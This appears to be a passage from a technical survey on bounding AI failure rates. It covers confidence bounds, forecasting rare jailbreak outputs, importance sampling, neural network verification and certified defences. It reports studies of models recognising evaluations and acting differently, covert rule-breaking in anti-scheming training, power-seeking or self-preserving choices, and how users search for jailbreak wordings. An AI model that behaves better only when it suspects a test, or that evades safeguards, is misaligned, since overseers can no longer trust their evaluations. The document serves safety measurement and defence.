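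To be confident in the chosen setting, a developer can test the settings in order, from the safest to the least strict, and stop at the first whose upper confidence bound is too high. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses this procedure to limit how much performance a reasoning model loses when the developer makes it more efficient. The procedure can end on an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one on the list wrongly passes its test. If the risk never falls as the settings become less strict, the probability of that is at most δ, however many settings are on the list.

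### Certificates for language models

*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bounds to certify language models. The researchers start with prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. They put a randomly drawn prefix in front of each prompt, such as a string of random tokens or a variation on a known jailbreak (a text that gets a model to ignore its safety training). A detector compares the answers for bias, and a Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into bounds on the probability of an unbiased response. Because the researchers defined the distribution D, they can draw independent samples from it. However, real users may write different prefixes, and small samples give only loose bounds. Fifty samples without a failure would support a failure rate of at most about 6%.

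Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to whole conversations. They link related questions in a graph, sample paths through it as conversations, and bound the probability that the model gives a catastrophic answer. The certified lower bound reached 70% for the worst model. A lower bound this high is good evidence that a model is dangerous under that distribution of conversations, and establishing it takes far fewer samples than showing that a model almost never fails.

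Applying test results to real use is more complicated for agents, because they can try a task repeatedly. Testers often divide a long dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testers can conclude if the agent never succeeds. Its example uses four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, and a target of at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, at 97.5% confidence.

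If every failure sends the agent back to the start, that record supports the target for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the target for only ten attempts. With k milestones, a small success probability p at each and a budget of B attempts, the chance of completing the task is roughly Bpᵏ in the first case and (Bp)ᵏ/k! in the second, so a larger budget raises that chance much more when progress is saved. A tester therefore has to know whether the agent can save files, keep a password or leave notes for its next attempt.

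### Bounds from the training data

Language models have already processed a vast amount of text in training, so it is tempting to use that text as the test. The trouble is that training selected the parameters to do well on exactly those examples. A generalisation bound corrects for this by adding a penalty for the number of models that training could have selected. For a loss between 0 and 1, one common form is

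> true loss ≤ training loss + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where C is the number of bits needed to write down the model and n is the number of independent training examples. Suppose n is ten million. A model that takes 100 million bits gets a penalty of about 1.9, so the bound is vacuous. If the developer can compress the model to one million bits, the penalty falls to about 0.19.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave informative bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters, but the models had to be trained in an extremely compressible form, which hurt the quality of their text. A later paper by Lotfi and colleagues, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, based the bound on the number of tokens instead of the much smaller number of documents. This allowed less severe compression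 and extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people were using.

These results show that large models learn patterns that carry over to new text. They bound how well a model predicts the next token in text like its training data, but they don't bound how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A few thousand fresh conversations, reliably judged, are more useful for estimating that rate than a generalisation bound over trillions of tokens.

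### Tests that resemble each other

A benchmark of 3,000 prompts may consist of 100 basic requests, each in 30 wordings. If the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the benchmark amounts to 100 independent tests, and observing no failures supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would support. If the model treats the wordings only partly alike, the effective number of tests is between 100 and 3,000. A safe procedure is to count each basic request as one test and mark it as failed if the model fails on any of its wordings.

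If testing finds no failures, the tester can't directly check whether failures cluster within requests. The tester can instead check something more common, such as refusals or minor factual errors. If these cluster within requests, dangerous failures may too.

Hidden common causes have the same effect across the steps of a task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which an agent succeeds at every step if a hidden condition holds, and at none if it does not. Suppose the condition is that the agent has found a leaked password, which happens in 1% of runs. Separate tests of two steps would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying these gives one in 10,000 for the whole task, when the true rate is 1%. The tester can detect this dependence by running the whole task from the beginning and comparing the completion rate with the product of the separate rates.

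### Use that differs from the tests

If no type of situation is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate under test conditions. If w is 10, a ceiling of 0.1% under test conditions becomes a ceiling of 1% in use. If users bring a type of situation that the tests could never include, no finite w exists and this method gives no bound on the failure rate in use. Ordinary software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

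A tester can detect a shift by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from logged user prompts. If it succeeds easily, the two sets differ, and the tester can look at which features the classifier relied on. Auditing a random sample of real conversations is more direct. Suppose the tests supported a ceiling of 0.1%, but specialists find ten failures in 3,000 real conversations. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would produce ten or more failures in only about one in 900 such audits, so the ceiling almost certainly does not apply to current use.

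### Users who search for failures

A determined user searches for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a chatbot's safety training, a user who tries 10,000 independently chosen wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a program can try them overnight. The user can then reuse the wording or publish it.

A tester can detect this kind of search in the logs by looking for accounts that send many variations of one request, and for the same unusual wording appearing in many accounts shortly after it first succeeds. Before release, the developer can pay skilled attackers and record how much effort they need to find a failure, but only a proof over the whole set of inputs would cover every wording.

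### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and never fails those, though it may fail in use. If it passes 3,000 tests, only 300 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves in use.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test example as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

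A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. That figure is a minimum for how often the model suspected a test, because it could have done so without writing it.

There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. The researchers therefore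 could not rule out that recognising the tests caused some of the improvement.

A tester can look for this effect by running the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and one built from real records. If the model fails more often in the realistic version, the failure-rate ceiling estimated from the artificial version is too low. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, although the absence of remarks about tests is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. The two failure rates could also match because the model recognised both versions as tests, so the tester still needs to audit conversations from actual use.

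## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, so a tester who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is, even if the model has never given it. The tester feeds in the prompt followed by the harmful answer, reads the probability of each answer token given the text before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. If the answer is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of about 16%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸. The tester would need about 100 million samples on average to see that answer once, but can calculate its probability with a single run of the model.

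Estimating the probability of rare failures lets a developer tell apart prompts that look the same in tests. Suppose one prompt leads to a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁵ and another with probability 10⁻¹². Both will almost certainly pass 1,000 tests. If users send each prompt a million times a day, the first will lead to about ten harmful answers a day and the second to about one every 2,700 years.

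However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can word the same dangerous instructions in countless ways. Researchers can't add them all up, so they either use one wording as a stand-in or sample more cleverly.

Low but real probabilities of harmful output seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models and had a classifier judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

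### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what happens when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they generated 100,000 prompts with a version of Claude that does not refuse requests. They measured how likely each prompt was to elicit one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or a keyword within that sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

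Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small evaluation probably won't include the worst ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate to them. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, and proceed as follows:

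1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and, for each, compute the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score, because a Gumbel tail is approximately straight on such a plot.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

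Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the worst in 100,000.

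The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluations. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the maximum among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

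Across all evaluation sizes, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would elicit the target sentence if the model answered each once. This chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to elicit the sentence. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20.

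Two further experiments measured behaviours other than producing a fixed sentence. In one, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. In cases where no evaluation prompt produced the keyword more than half the time but a later prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. In the other, they varied the instructions that a business might give a model and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The method's predictions of the highest probability were off by only about five percentage points on average, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

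### Importance sampling

A forecast of this kind needs the elicitation probability of each prompt, which is expensive to measure when harmful answers are rare and have many wordings. Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws N answers from a modified model q that misbehaves more often than the original model p, and computes

> estimate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful answers y

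Suppose the original model can give two harmful answers to a prompt, A with probability 8 in ten million and B with probability 2 in ten million, so the true total is one in a million. The modified model gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. The tester weights each harmful answer by its original probability divided by its new one. Each A counts as 0.0000008/0.4 and each B as 0.0000002/0.1, both of which are two in a million. In 100 samples the tester will see about 50 harmful answers, whose weights add up to 100 in a million. Dividing by 100 gives the true total of one in a million, which would take several million samples to estimate from the original model.

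The method can go badly wrong if the modified model rarely gives the harmful answer that the original model is most likely to give. Suppose that answer is A, and the modified model gives it only once in 10,000 samples but gives B half the time. About 99% of the time, 100 samples will contain no A, and the estimate will be around 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. The other 1% of the time, a single A will push the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low, with nothing in the sample to suggest a problem.

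Long answers make this harder, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probability than the modified one does, that answer has a weight of about 17,000.

### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a method that does not need to find any failures. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate how often a random input, such as a string of English words or pieces of Python code, makes the model output a particular token. The model always chose its most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input.

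The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true frequency of each output token, and selected tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

Both importance sampling methods look for inputs that raise the model's score for the target token. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

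The alternative is to extrapolate from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so about 65,000 real activations yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

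Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Converted into factors, the typical errors were:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and its random-walk version did best on the largest model. But these errors make every method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers first corrected each method's estimates using the known frequencies of other tokens. A developer facing a truly rare failure has no such frequencies to use.

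QLD's weakness is its assumption that the two parts are independent. Its estimates improved with more samples but levelled off below the accuracy of importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this assumption as the likely cause. QLD makes the two parts uncorrelated, which guarantees independence only under stronger assumptions, for example that the activations jointly follow a bell curve.

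Wu and Hilton still see promise in the approach because importance sampling works only if somebody can find inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Inputs that set off a hidden trigger in a model could be similarly hard to find. Heuristic arguments extend this idea by estimating a network's behaviour from its internal structure.

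### Tests on larger models

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used importance sampling and has moved from single tokens to whole answers. Angell and colleagues create the modified model by "steering", which means adding a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. On models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

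They checked these estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. Some of the published estimates are much lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also requires access to the model's parameters and depends on a classifier to recognise harm.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their method on much rarer events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. They retrain the model to make the event more likely, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. For one family of events, the appearance of certain tokens in the output with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting training as well as sampling. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than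 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Checking the method takes so many samples that they used only two small models, the larger of which, Gemma-2, has 2.6 billion parameters.

Outsiders can usually see only a commercial model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore work towards rare events in stages. For example, they might first find the length that 10% of answers exceed, then generate new prompts whose answers are at least that long, and find the length that 10% of those answers exceed. After five stages, they reach a length that an answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ of exceeding.

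They applied this to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But they studied only excessive length and repetition in answers, and tested the two commercial models only for length. The method would be harder to apply to a rule that an answer either breaks or doesn't, because there are no intermediate stages. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

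### Why these are estimates and not bounds

None of these methods gives an upper bound ε that holds with a stated confidence. Extreme value theory describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, but it doesn't bound the error of a line fitted through ten points at a particular n. QLD depends on an independence assumption that is at best approximately true.

Importance sampling can guarantee a lower bound on the failure rate, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. An unbiased estimate is right on average and never negative, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. The same estimate gives no comparable upper bound, because the modified model may almost never produce the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give. Yang and colleagues likewise note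 that the ratios they observe with their method cannot be used to certify that it has covered unseen failures. Adding samples from the original model makes an upper bound possible, but for answers the modified model rarely gives, that bound is again only about 3/n, where n is the number of samples from the original model.

The estimates are still useful for deciding which prompts to investigate and whether a failure rate is nearer to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸.

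### When a tail forecast fails

A forecast from 1,000 prompts can fail because the prompts don't include a dangerous type. If one user in 50,000 sends a jailbreak that works, there is a 98% chance that the evaluation contains no example of it, and the line through the ten highest scores may not reflect it. The forecaster can reduce this risk by listing known types of attack and testing each separately, but cannot rule out types that nobody has listed.

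Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. But attackers adapt their prompts, and small changes in wording can have large effects. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer one of them harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. Before release, a forecaster can compare the evaluation prompts with logs from a beta test and paraphrase the highest-scoring prompts to see whether the forecast changes.

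The straight line may also be wrong. The forecaster can plot the scores to see whether the tail looks straight. They can then refit the line with the top 5, 20 and 50 scores, repeat the fit on random subsets of the prompts, and try the other two families of extreme value distributions. If these forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000, reporting only one would be misleading.

A fixed sentence can be a poor proxy for harm, since a model may avoid that sentence and give the same instructions in different words. Sampling many answers to a few dozen prompts would show whether the prompts most likely to elicit the sentence also produce harmful answers most often. Testers can check importance sampling in a similar way, by trying it on failures common enough to count directly and by comparing estimates from two differently modified models.

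The most direct check is to forecast a maximum that is already known. A developer with 100,000 measured prompts can hide 99,000 of them, forecast the highest elicitation probability from the remaining 1,000, and see how the error grows as the forecast covers more prompts. Jones and colleagues did this over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has tested it over that range. They also suggest that developers keep measuring the highest elicitation probability after release and update the forecast as real prompts arrive.

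## Proving that a neural network meets a specification

A forecast of rare failures can miss a type of input that nobody thought to include, whereas a proof over a set of inputs covers every input in the set. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the specification on every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input for which it doesn't.

Much of the interest in such proofs comes from adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. An attacker who has the network's parameters can find them by projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any pixel that has moved further than allowed, and repeats. This search follows the local slope from a few starting points, so it can miss adversarial inputs.

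The usual specification is local robustness, which requires that no change of up to δ in each pixel alters a photograph's label.

### Bounds on a small network

Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't try them all. Interval arithmetic instead pushes whole ranges through the network:

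1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
3. By the same reasoning, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
4. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

The ceiling of 2 is sound but too loose to settle the question. It is an over-approximation because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

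Splitting the problem removes the impossible case. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and y is again at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the network meets the specification.

Branch and bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole set and stops if that proves the specification. Otherwise it splits the set into parts, bounds each one, and keeps splitting those still undecided. It can split on whether a neuron is active (its weighted sum is positive), as in the example, or on the range of an input. Halving both input ranges in the example gives four squares, and interval arithmetic gives a ceiling of 1 in each.

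The computation required can grow exponentially because each split can double the number of parts. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷² parts. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never higher than the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons in the example with their lines gives

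> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

This is the exact maximum, found without splitting. Interval arithmetic did not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs, whereas the lines keep x₁ and x₂ in the formula, where they cancel. In a deep network the lines are usually inexact and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split.

### Why no known method is always fast

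Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

One of the test sets that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The matching network has an input that produces a certain output only if such a choice exists, so verifying the network also solves the puzzle.

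A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, within the time limit.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues produced the best-known early result by verifying networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers wanted to replace with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

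Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats a neuron's weighted sum and its output as separate variables and temporarily allows mismatches between them. It repairs the mismatches one at a time, splitting on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and tightens the bounds on the variables as it goes. After splitting on about 10% of the neurons, Reluplex could often settle the rest from the bounds alone.

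| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, under one set of conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
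| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification.

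Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five points. For one point, the proof took six seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and about four hours when the limit was 0.1.

### The verifiers in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

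The winner was α,β-CROWN, whose team had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). It replaces each ReLU with straight lines, as in the small example, and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound (the α in its name). When it has to split the problem, it uses the constraints from the split to compute each part's bounds (the β). Graphics processors let it handle many parts at once. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

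Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

All 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks are now routine. Three tools solved every one within the limit of about two minutes each, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, proved dozens of them in under three seconds each. The results of α,β-CROWN on other networks vary more:

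| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Demand for electricity | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Indoor object classifier | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Pixels, as the camera moves by around 0.01 mm or turns very slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
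| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These proportions don't show how robust the networks are in general, because people chose the problems to test the tools. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify or an attack could break.

A more informative measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network labels 83.5% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, another network labels 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.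 On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy is 28.4% for changes of up to 1/255.

### When the verifier is wrong

Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, while Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

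A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, of which α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT's claims may be correct, but that test could hardly expose a false proof because most of the images with counterexamples had been removed from it. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other tests.

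SobolBox, another entrant, reports that a property holds if a search of the network's outputs finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet the tool got full marks on two of the tests.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds every result. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

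The remedy is for each tool to output a certificate, a proof that a small, simple program can check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring certificates is a long-term goal of the competition. Until then, an engineer can run two independently written verifiers and treat a result as doubtful if only one can prove it.

### Randomized smoothing

The methods above examine every layer of a network, so they scale poorly to large ones. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, but its guarantee applies to a modified classifier. This classifier runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this guarantee holds.

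Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and the network labels a noisy copy of a photograph "stop sign" with probability p. An attacker then changes the photograph by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. The guarantee depends on how far the probability of "stop sign" can fall:

1. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the direction of the attacker's change matters. Along that direction, the noisy copies follow a bell curve centred on 0 before the attack and on r after it.
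2. The network could be any function, so the calculation assumes the worst arrangement, in which it says "stop sign" only for copies that lie below some cut-off along that direction. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, implies that no other arrangement with the same p loses more probability when the centre moves.
3. For a share p of the original copies to lie below the cut-off, it has to be at σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this.
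4. After the attack, the share below the cut-off is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
5. This share stays above one half, so "stop sign" still wins the vote, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The guaranteed radius is therefore

> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it, which makes the guarantee statistical. The tester first uses a small batch of noisy copies to find the most common label, then draws a fresh batch, counts how often that label appears, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to get a lower bound on p. If all the copies in a fresh batch of 688 get that label, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 1.16.

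More samples increase the radius only a little. Even 100,000 copies that all receive the same label raise it only to about 1.9. To certify a much larger radius, the tester has to add more noise, which makes the inputs harder for the network to classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this limit on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25, basic randomized smoothing certified 69.0% of the digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1. With σ = 0.5, it certified 70.6% at a radius of 1 and none at 2.

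Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy photographs. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a popular remedy, which is to add the noise, remove most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and then classify the result. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used this method to reach a certified accuracy of about 71% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows their set-up, with a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of the unaltered validation photographs.

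These radii are small for a photograph. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, is enough to reach a radius of 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee.

### Certified defences for language models

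Text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* notes that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise has no clear meaning for such inputs. Researchers have therefore tried deleting tokens, randomly scrambling characters, and bounding changes to the numbers that represent tokens inside the network.

**Erase-and-check** defends against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erasing tokens from the prompt in many ways, running the filter on every version, and rejecting the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens and the procedure tries every way of erasing up to d tokens, one of the versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original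 request, the system rejects the disguised one too.

The running time depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. If they all come at the end, guarding against up to 20 takes 21 checks. If up to five could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the procedure needs about 79 million checks. Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the number of erased tokens grows, especially when the filter is the language model Llama 2.

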